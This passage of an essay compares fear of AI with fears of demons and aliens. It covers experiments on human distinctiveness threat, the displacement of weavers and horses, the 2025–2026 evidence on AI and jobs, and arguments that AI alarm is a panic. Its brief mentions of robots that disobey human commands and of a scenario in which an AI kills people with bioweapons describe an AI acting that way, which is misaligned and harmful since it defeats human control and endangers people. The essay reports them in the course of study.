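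Modern national opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so nobody can measure whether fear of AI is more widespread than fear of demons was. Belief in demons was probably close to universal in sixteenth-century Europe, but modern polls show that inferring fear from belief would be misleading. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable data over long periods is rare even for AI.

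## Experiments on challenges to human uniqueness

Polls can measure how many people fear AI, demons or aliens, but they can't show whether the three fears have the same cause. Human distinctiveness threat, the discomfort people feel when something else has a trait they think is uniquely human, is the possible shared cause that psychologists have tested most directly. If it is the shared cause, a talking ape, a humanlike robot and a clever alien should all disturb people for much the same reason.

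### What the threat is and how psychologists measure it

According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to be clearly different from others. A group that becomes too similar can therefore seem threatening even if it does no harm. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) apply this to robots that could pass for people. They compare such robots to impostors and cite research in which gay participants felt that a straight person claiming to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups.

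The theory of distinctiveness threat concerns similarity to humans, not superiority over them. An animal that equalled us at something might blur the boundary between humans and other beings, while a machine could surpass us in an inhuman way and leave that boundary as clear as before. Strong evidence for the theory would therefore not automatically explain the fear of being surpassed in intelligence.

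Psychologists usually measure the threat to humans' special status by asking how far people agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines". Many also measure what they call realistic threat, which combines danger to people's jobs and resources with danger to their physical safety.

Differences between two groups are easier to compare across experiments when expressed in standard deviations, which measure how much individual answers vary. By convention, psychologists call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

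### Robots that look human

Ferrari and his colleagues showed 182 Italian adults photographs of either mechanical robots such as a robotic snake, humanoids with a roughly human shape, or androids built to look exactly like people. Participants then rated four statements about damage to humans, for example that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence or would soon control humans. The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The averages for androids and mechanical robots differed by about 0.7 standard deviations.

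In a second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three types. Androids again scored highest for damage, at 4.16 against 2.78 for mechanical robots. The students also thought that androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines the most, and this partly accounted for the difference in perceived damage.

These effects are sizeable, but they do not show that people were afraid. A score of 4 meant "neither agree nor disagree", so participants in the first study tended to disagree with the statements, even about androids, and those in the second were close to neutral. The use of photographs may also have exaggerated negative reactions. When other researchers had 24 people interact with an android, most of the recorded comments included some positive feelings.

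In the first study, the robots' humanlike looks explained the perceived damage, but the minds that participants attributed to them did not. Three later studies using the same types of robot found a similar pattern. This seems to count against the idea that people were reacting to a rival mind, although participants attributed little mind to any of the robots. On a scale from 1 to 7, even the androids averaged only 2.4 for the capacity to feel and 3.2 for capacities such as planning and self-control.

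### Robots that outperform or disobey people

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some participants saw Geminoid, an android built to look like its engineer, and others saw NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. Some heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest heard only that robots could do these things. All participants then rated how threatening they found robots in general.

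| Robot in the video | What viewers heard about ability | Threat to human identity (1–7) | Threat to jobs, resources and safety (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Robots outperform humans | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| Android | Robots can do the tasks | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| Humanoid | Robots outperform humans | 3.65 | 4.25 |
| Humanoid | Robots can do the tasks | 3.74 | 4.49 |

People felt more threatened only when robots both looked human and were said to outperform humans. Among those who heard that robots outperform humans, the android raised the perceived threat to identity by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the humanoid, and the perceived threat to jobs, resources and safety by about 0.5. Superior ability had no effect on its own, which the researchers had not expected.

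If people simply feared being surpassed, the humanoid should have worried them too. But the test was rather weak, because many participants must already have known that computers beat people at chess. The two robots also differed in ways other than how human they looked, and NAO may just have seemed friendlier.

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots that could supposedly disregard human commands, or of robots that could only follow them. People who saw the robots that could disobey viewed robots in general as a greater threat, both to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain the negative reactions, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger explanation. That makes sense, because a machine that ignores orders is a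 practical problem whether or not it makes people feel less special.

Two more online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, tested reactions to something close to the mind-reading that Augustine attributed to demons. People found robots that could read human minds eerie, and were less averse to robots that could read emotions. They were apparently more disturbed by a robot with an ability no human has than by one with a human ability, although distinctiveness threat would seem to predict the opposite.

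### How news about AI changes what people value

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people often responded defensively, by talking about what AI still could not do. They listed twenty human attributes (Simmons, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023). AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love.

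In an experiment by Santoro and Monin, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Across five studies with 5,111 participants, the researchers found that merely mentioning advances in AI produced this "AI Effect".

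Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but their participants attached more importance to love and morality without attaching any less to logic. This only partly fits the common complaint that people move the goalposts whenever machines succeed at something, and that chess, for example, stopped counting as a typically human skill once computers could play it.

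This resembles the Brethren of Purity's fable, in which holiness was the humans' only remaining claim after the animals had matched their every skill. But the experiment measured what people value, not how uncomfortable they feel. Someone who learns that machines can use language might calmly conclude that being human must involve more than language.

The participants did not believe that AI had surpassed humans. When Santoro and Monin asked 200 people to compare the two, the respondents rated humans as more capable on all twenty attributes, including doing computations. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether people who now use such models routinely still feel threatened. The experiment would be worth repeating, since few people today can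 think that humans are better than computers at arithmetic.

Other research suggests that robots that match humans and robots that surpass them can have opposite effects on how people view other people. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in which people watched a robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as invasive tracking. Seeing the robot as more human apparently led them to see people as more like machines. In a second experiment with 451 people, the effect reversed when the researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision.

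Machines that do apparently human things can also attract people. Marketing researchers reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it because it seemed more magical to them when it performed such tasks. Distinctiveness threat is therefore not the only reaction to a machine with human abilities, and for some people it may not be the main one.

### Judging work by generative AI

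Most of the recent experiments test how people judge text and images produced by generative AI. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people judge creative writing more harshly if they believe AI produced it, and that this bias is very difficult to remove.

Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, found a related effect in much better samples than most of these studies used. They asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. All participants saw the same slogans, but some were told that a human professional wrote them and others that an AI system did. People found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI.

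A threat to human uniqueness could explain both results, but so could simpler factors. In experiments on AI art, people judged a work more favorably the more effort they believed had gone into it, and they may assume that machine-made art takes hardly any effort.

*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) offers unusual evidence against the threat explanation. In the experiment it describes, 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside versions by the language model GPT-4. The passages had correct labels naming the writer, swapped labels, or no labels. The labels biased people towards supposedly human writing by 13.7 percentage points, and AI models by 34.3 points.

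AI models presumably have no human identity to defend, so a preference for work labelled as human-made does not prove that the judge feels threatened. The models may have learned the preference from human writing, and it could still have begun there as a defence of human uniqueness. But people could equally learn it from one another, as they do other opinions about art, without feeling threatened by AI.

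### Animals and reminders of death

The best-known experiments on how people see themselves in relation to animals come from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by relying on their culture's values and their own self-esteem. In *I am not an animal* (2001), Goldenberg, Pyszczynski and colleagues argued that people want to be distinct from animals partly because animals remind them of death. In their first study, reminders of death made participants more disgusted by animals and bodily products.

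In the second study, participants wrote about either their own death or another unpleasant subject, then judged an essay. Those who wrote about death gave a higher rating to an essay describing humans as distinct from animals. The difference was very large, at 1.13 standard deviations, but the two groups had only 20 people in total, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.17 to 2.07.

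In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated this comparison with 128 psychology students in Barcelona. Half wrote about what would happen to them when they died, and half about dental pain. All then read a translation of the original essay and answered six questions about it and its author. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance.

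Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about being different from animals. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Spanish students rated the essay almost exactly as the American control group had.

Related findings have also failed to replicate. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) had 21 laboratories test 2,220 people for another classic effect, in which reminders of death make people defend their culture's values more strongly. They could not reproduce it under any conditions, and the average effect size was 0.07. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report several more failures in *Not so terrifying after all?* Some of the original successes were probably published because journals prefer positive results. When Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues corrected for this bias in a collection of 277 earlier studies, the average effect fell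 by 37%. Some effect remained, so the theory may be right that thoughts of death have some influence.

People may still like to think of themselves as different from animals, whether or not this has anything to do with death. In an experiment with Chinese participants, *Death and beauty* reports an average rating of 4.81 for an essay saying that humans are unique and 3.86 for one saying they are similar to animals. The difference is large, but the higher-rated essay may simply have been better written. Neither essay described an animal cleverer than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about the fears in Wells's stories.

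### Alien microbes and helpful spirits

In 2018, Jung Yul Kwon, Hannah Bercovici, Katja Cunningham and Michael Varnum published the main experiments on reactions to extraterrestrial life. They asked 501 people online to write about how they, and humanity in general, would react to the discovery of alien microbes. Another 256 people responded to a real newspaper story, either about the claim that a meteorite from Mars contained fossil microbes or about scientists creating synthetic life in a laboratory.

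Software then counted the emotional words in their answers. Across these studies and a pilot study of news coverage, positive words outnumbered negative ones, and words about reward outnumbered words about risk. People expected their own reactions to be more positive than other people's. These responses are almost the opposite of the collapse that Michael and his colleagues speculated about for Brookings in 1960.

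A microbe, however, challenges only the belief that life is unique to Earth, not human intellectual superiority, and Varnum's group did not ask participants whether they felt less special. The group also examined news coverage of the idea that 'Oumuamua, an object from another star system that passed the Sun in 2017, might be an alien spacecraft. That coverage was mostly positive too, but how journalists discuss a remote possibility is a poor guide to how people would react to a confirmed superior mind.

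In the newspaper experiment, people responded more positively to the Martian microbes than to the synthetic life. This suggests that people may be warier of something humans have made than of something they have found, but the evidence is weak because the two stories also differed in other ways.

The most relevant experiments on spirits suggest that believing in them is a source of comfort rather than fear. In 2006, Ara Norenzayan and Ian Hansen reported that reminders of death strengthened people's belief in God and other supernatural agents. If so, people can turn to a greater mind when they feel threatened. But this research used the same kind of reminder as the failed replications, so its results call for the same caution.

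### The comparison that is missing

The evidence for a common mechanism is uneven. The evidence for distinctiveness threat is reasonable for robots that look human and much weaker for AI without a body. The animal experiments show some sign of a preference for human uniqueness, but it is doubtful that thoughts of death explain it. The experiments on aliens and spirits did not measure the threat. Differences between the results are also hard to interpret because the researchers used different questions and very different materials, such as photographs of androids and news stories about microbes.

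No experiment seems to have compared people's reactions to a spirit, an animal, an alien and a machine. Researchers could give participants the same description of a newly discovered mind, but attribute it at random to one of the four. Half the participants could read that it equals humans at language and reasoning, and half that it far surpasses them. Everyone would then answer the same questions about human uniqueness, danger and fear. The experiment would need about 1,400 people, fewer than Klein and colleagues tested, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of the eight groups.

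If the threat to uniqueness rose by a similar amount for all four beings, and predicted fear even among people who saw the same degree of danger, the common-cause version of the continuity claim would be much better supported. That would not show that any of the fears was mistaken, since people might react the same way to a harmless mind and a dangerous one.

The hardest part would be making the four descriptions equally believable. Most people know that AI exists, but many do not believe in spirits, so someone who is unmoved by a story about a brilliant demon may simply not believe it. The researchers could recruit people who believe in all four kinds of being, but they might be unusual in other ways.

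## What happened when a more capable rival arrived

Experiments can help explain why people fear a superior mind, but not what would happen if one appeared. Better evidence comes from cases in which a rival proved more capable, or at least cheaper. No recorded case involves a non-human mind that surpassed humans in general ability. The power loom had no mind, and the newcomers who displaced whole species or peoples were human.

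### Weavers and the machinery question

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites, after their mythical leader Ned Ludd, broke into workshops and smashed machines. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men for Luddite crimes at York in January 1813.

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes any new technology, but in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) think people have greatly exaggerated the original Luddites' fear of losing their jobs to machines. The Nottingham rioters cared more about low wages and working practices, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. The wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth, however, clearly did try to slow mechanisation.

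The handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home, had the most to lose. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, a weaver's average weekly wage in Bolton fell from 33 shillings in 1795 to 14 in 1815 and about five and a half by the early 1830s. Machines explain only the later part of this fall, since Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. The trade was already overcrowded by then because it was easy to learn. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, yet the number of cotton handloom weavers had stayed near 240,000 through most of the 1820s. It dropped below 50,000 by 1850. Many weavers had no better option and kept working for less, so their pay fell long before most of their jobs disappeared.

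Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that machines caused large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. The early machines could do only a few of the things people do, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created new industries, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

But the gains came slowly. By one estimate they cite, British wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. A weaver aged 25 in 1815 could have correctly feared that machines would ruin him, even though they did not ruin workers in general.

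The economist David Ricardo at first thought machinery benefited every class, because it would make goods cheaper without changing the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say he had been wrong about the workers.

He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers to produce food and other necessities. Every year they produce £15,000 worth. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. One year he has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can now employ fewer than half as many workers.

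The example works only if the money for the machine comes out of the fund for wages. Ricardo thought this would happen only in limited circumstances, and that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* later gave much the same reason why nobody could safely give up machines.

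### Horses and tractors

Machines displaced horses from work much more completely than they displaced weavers. The number of horses on American farms peaked at about 21 million around 1915, and the national horse population fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Over roughly the same period, tractors on farms increased from almost none to more than 4.5 million. The United States still has several million horses, but people keep them mostly for riding and racing, much as people still play chess although computers are better at it.

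In 1910, after decades of rapid invention, horses were still indispensable in farming, transport and war. Railways had even increased the demand for them, because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. A forecast based on the nineteenth-century record would have been badly wrong, because the use of working horses later declined.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief used horses to show that output per worker is a misleading statistic. If tractors replace eight of a farm's ten horses and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises fivefold, even though the remaining two work no harder. A rise in workers' measured productivity therefore doesn't prove that their jobs are safe.

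Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production just as horses had. He expected this because, as he wrote in 1982, earlier machines had replaced muscle but computers were starting to do mental work, beginning with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones (reproduced in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

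American unemployment was above 10% when Leontief wrote this, after rising from one business cycle to the next. That trend then ended, and median real wages have not fallen as he feared. Mokyr and colleagues recall another failed prediction, from a union leader quoted in 1995, that within thirty years 2% of the workforce could produce everything people wanted. Yet they find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, because the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not read, compare or reason.

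Economists usually reply to Leontief that people are not like horses. Horses owned nothing, so they got none of the profit from tractors, and they could not retrain for new jobs. They also could not vote for public support, so farmers could stop breeding them and send the surplus to slaughter.

However, retraining helps only while some other task still pays enough to live on. Suppose a translator can finish 20 pages a day and needs $60 a day for food and rent, so she must earn $3 a page. If a machine translates just as well for less than $3 a page, no client will pay her enough to live on.

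| Machine's price per page | The most she can earn in a day | Left after food and rent |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | $40 |
| $3 | $60 | $0 |
| $2 | $40 | −$20 |

At $2 a page she might still find clients, but she could not live on what they paid. The machine only has to translate as well as she does at a lower price. If she can earn $90 a day as a carer, she will change jobs and be a little worse off than when she earned $100. If machines push the pay for every job she could do below $60, no job will be worth retraining for.

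Economists sometimes answer with comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it can be more productive to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. That is a good reason to expect some work for humans, but it does not guarantee a living wage.

Machines could also make living cheaper. If food and rent fell to $30 a day, the translator could manage on $40. But machines can also raise the cost of living. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), pointed out that a machine can lower wages if it uses up more of the goods workers consume than it produces. Computers need electricity and land, which people also need.

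Unlike retraining, owning property and voting can protect people's incomes even if their work is worth nothing. A person with shares in the machines could live on the dividends, and voters could tax the owners to support everyone else. The comparison with horses overlooks this source of security. But most people own little besides their ability to work, and workers have won many of their political gains partly by threatening to strike. It is hard to know how long votes would protect people whose labour nobody needed.

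### Extinctions and conquest

Many large animals died out after modern humans spread into their habitats. Australia had lost most of its largest land animals by about 40,000 years ago. North America lost more than 30 genera of large mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, towards the end of the last ice age. Researchers still disagree about how much of the North American loss was caused by the changing climate of the time.

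New Zealand offers clearer evidence, because its climate was fairly stable when Polynesian settlers arrived in the thirteenth century. Within about two hundred years, all nine species of moa, a group of flightless birds, were extinct. The settlers ate the birds and their eggs and burned the forests where the moa lived, though they had no hostility toward them.

Human intellect very probably contributed to these losses, since people planned together and hunted with weapons and fire. Africa lost a smaller share of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt as humans gradually became better hunters. If so, how fast a rival improves matters as well as how capable it becomes.

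Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago as modern humans spread across Europe, are the closest known example of a rival mind losing its place to ours. But we don't know whether modern humans were cleverer. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and made complex tools. They also lived in small, scattered groups that might have died out anyway. They interbred with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have a little Neanderthal DNA.

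Colonial conquest, which Wells used to justify his Martians in *The War of the Worlds*, is much worse evidence about superior minds. The conquerors and the conquered belonged to the same species, and there is no good reason to think either group was more intelligent. The conquerors won because of weapons, disease and organisation.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. His men had steel weapons, horses and guns, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox had already killed a large part of the city's population. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the emperor Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. Violence and disease killed most of them, and in the 1830s the colonial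 government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island.

When the other side had similar weapons and organisation, the result could be different. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with modern rifles defeated the Italians at Adwa and kept the country independent.

We can therefore learn little from conquest about what a greater intellect would do to us. But people have lost their land, self-rule and often their lives to conquerors who were no cleverer than they were. An AI system, or a group of people using one, might likewise be very dangerous without surpassing humans in general, if it had a large enough advantage in weapons or organisation.

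### AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Language models can do a wider range of mental work than any earlier machine, so they are the most direct test of Leontief's prediction. So far, the American economy as a whole shows little sign that they are displacing workers. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). That figure makes the job market look stronger than it is, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the workforce is shrinking. But Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that investment in AI has increased hiring in factories and construction.

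Young people seem to be having more trouble. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

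The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising. One possible explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has, more easily than knowledge from years of practice.

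Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. When they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else could be hurting graduates, or the adjustment could be hiding part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at much of what colleges teach.

The main objection is that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off afterwards. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, using unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk in each broad group of occupations. The change closely followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve started raising in March 2022. Once Frank and colleagues took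 interest rates into account, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply to this kind of criticism in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They argue that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. In their August update, they add that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Many new graduates cannot claim unemployment benefits, so they are missing from the insurance records. To cover them, Frank and colleagues also studied millions of LinkedIn profiles, and found that the class of 2021 was already entering exposed jobs at a lower rate than earlier classes. But those data end in December 2024, before much of the widening in the gap.

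Both sides are probably partly right. In *You're (not) Hired*, an analysis of government employment records at the US Census Bureau, Tucker (2026) found that over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, early-career employment fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer people. Tucker estimates that monetary policy, including interest rates, may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring.

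Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis give AI a smaller role. They attribute 2.9 percentage points of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025 to a shortage of openings, and 1.1 points to employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. But the researchers counted job advertisements that asked for AI skills, as Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* explains, and did not measure whether firms were using AI to replace people.

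Other researchers find no clear effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop is not counted as unemployed, though there is one fewer young programmer. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It ruled out effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, but its records also end in December 2024.

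Companies' own explanations are less reliable. American employers cited AI in 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026). A firm that is cutting jobs because it hired too many people or is losing money may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, which critics call AI-washing.

If AI affected workers as the power loom affected the weavers, pay might fall before jobs did. Among freelance writers on one online platform, for example, jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The wider evidence conflicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted by hiring less and have hardly changed base pay, and Business Today reports that advertised pay is higher in jobs exposed to AI than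 in others. But Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) reports that workers' share of American business output fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share was falling long before language models existed, so AI cannot be the only cause. The economist Daron Acemoglu nevertheless expects AI to affect wages more than employment.

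Many firms have also barely begun to use AI well. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks. But he says only about a third of companies' experiments with it succeed. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive.

Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in the same article that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. He and two colleagues describe a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans, or roughly 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. Elmendorf thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but expects most of those affected to find new work. That requires enough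 jobs that people can still do at a wage they can live on.

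## What past false alarms say about AI

Machines could indeed do the handloom weavers' work more cheaply, but people have also predicted many disasters that never came. A common argument against the fear of AI is that it resembles those false alarms and so is probably false too.

Sceptics had been making this argument for years when a new wave of alarm about AI began in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, left the AI company Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%.

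### Mueller's list of failed alarms

Later that month the political scientist John Mueller (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that such worries are not new. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Instead the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI.

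The list is weaker than it looks because some of the disasters on it happened or still could. The "next war" did come and killed tens of millions of people, although armies hardly used the poison gas that people had feared. Anyone who had ignored the warning would have been badly prepared. Several other entries are about nuclear war, which is still possible. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a similar list that includes global warming, which is still going on. It is too early to call an undated forecast false just because the disaster hasn't happened.

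Other writers make the same argument with varying confidence. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the fear of AI as one more technology scare and maintains that every earlier one was mistaken. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron recalls the failed predictions in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment. He accepts that this time could be different but would bet against it.

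Miron's version is better because it claims only a probability. Explaining why the alarms keep proving false would make it stronger. A run of false alarms might be luck, but if some process produces alarms whether or not there is danger, the next alarm deserves little trust.

Mueller also complains that people who fear AI have protected themselves from embarrassment. Morgenthau sounded certain and lost credibility as the years passed, but someone who gives a 10% chance of doom can claim ten years later to have been 90% right. Hubinger's estimate has this problem, but some forecasts are easier to test. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If nothing like this has happened by 2031, that will count against the scenario.

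### Orben's cycle of technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), offers the kind of explanation that Mueller's list lacks. Orben begins with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of American children and reported in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People had worried about novels in much the same way, and later worried about comics, television, video games and smartphones. Orben thinks these panics follow a four-stage cycle.

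1. **Panic creation.** People see a new technology as a force that changes society and that nobody can steer. They link it to something that already troubles them, such as violence among teenagers.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, which can also distract voters from harder problems such as inequality. They then leave it to scientists to find an answer.
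3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether comics make children violent. Only later do they ask which comics affect which children.
4. **No progress, and a new panic.** The research is too slow to guide policy. A newer technology then attracts everyone's attention, and the cycle starts again.

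Parts of Orben's account fit AI well, especially the feeling that nobody can steer the technology. But the panics Orben describes, such as the one over comic books, were mostly about harm to children, not about a technology outwitting people.

The cycle explains why alarms recur, but it doesn't show how often they are mistaken. In Orben's account, people stop worrying about a technology when a newer one arrives, whether or not anyone has found out if the old one was harmful. Television ended the worry about radio in this way, regardless of what radio did to children. Orben also warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do, and she thinks someone will eventually invent a harmful one.

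### Whether the fear of AI is a moral panic

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat to social values, far out of proportion to the harm the threat does. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn the people involved, and experts offer remedies. The authorities then introduce measures that often outlast the alarm.

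Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that public alarm about AI follows this pattern on the surface but differs from it in two ways. The panics Cohen described came from outsiders who disapproved of a group, whereas the heads of AI companies are among those warning loudest about AI. The target is also an imaginary superhuman machine instead of a marginalised group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix think the warnings work as advertising, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. They also think talk of extinction distracts from what AI companies are already doing to jobs, privacy and the environment.

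They describe the social anxieties behind the panic as "genuine and justified", but object to blaming those anxieties on a single thing called "AI" when the term covers many different technologies.

Calling the fear of extinction a moral panic assumes that the danger is small. Cohen could compare newspaper reports of fights between gangs of young people at English seaside towns with the actual damage, but nobody can make that comparison for an extinction that has not happened. Luccioni and LaCroix rely instead on the premise that superintelligence is speculative and may never exist. That premise needs its own defence, and it has become harder to defend as AI has solved famous problems in mathematics. Their point about distraction doesn't depend on this premise, since a real danger can distract people from other real dangers.

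### The choice of reference class

The rule of succession, which Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, is a classic way to estimate how likely the next alarm is to be true if every earlier one was false. It treats alarms as draws from an urn in which an unknown share, *p*, are true, and initially assumes that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

After *n* false alarms and no true ones, the plausibility of each value of *p* is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so lower values are more plausible. Averaging over all the values with these weights gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next alarm is true. If *s* of the *n* alarms were true, the probability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the fraction of true alarms after adding one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record.

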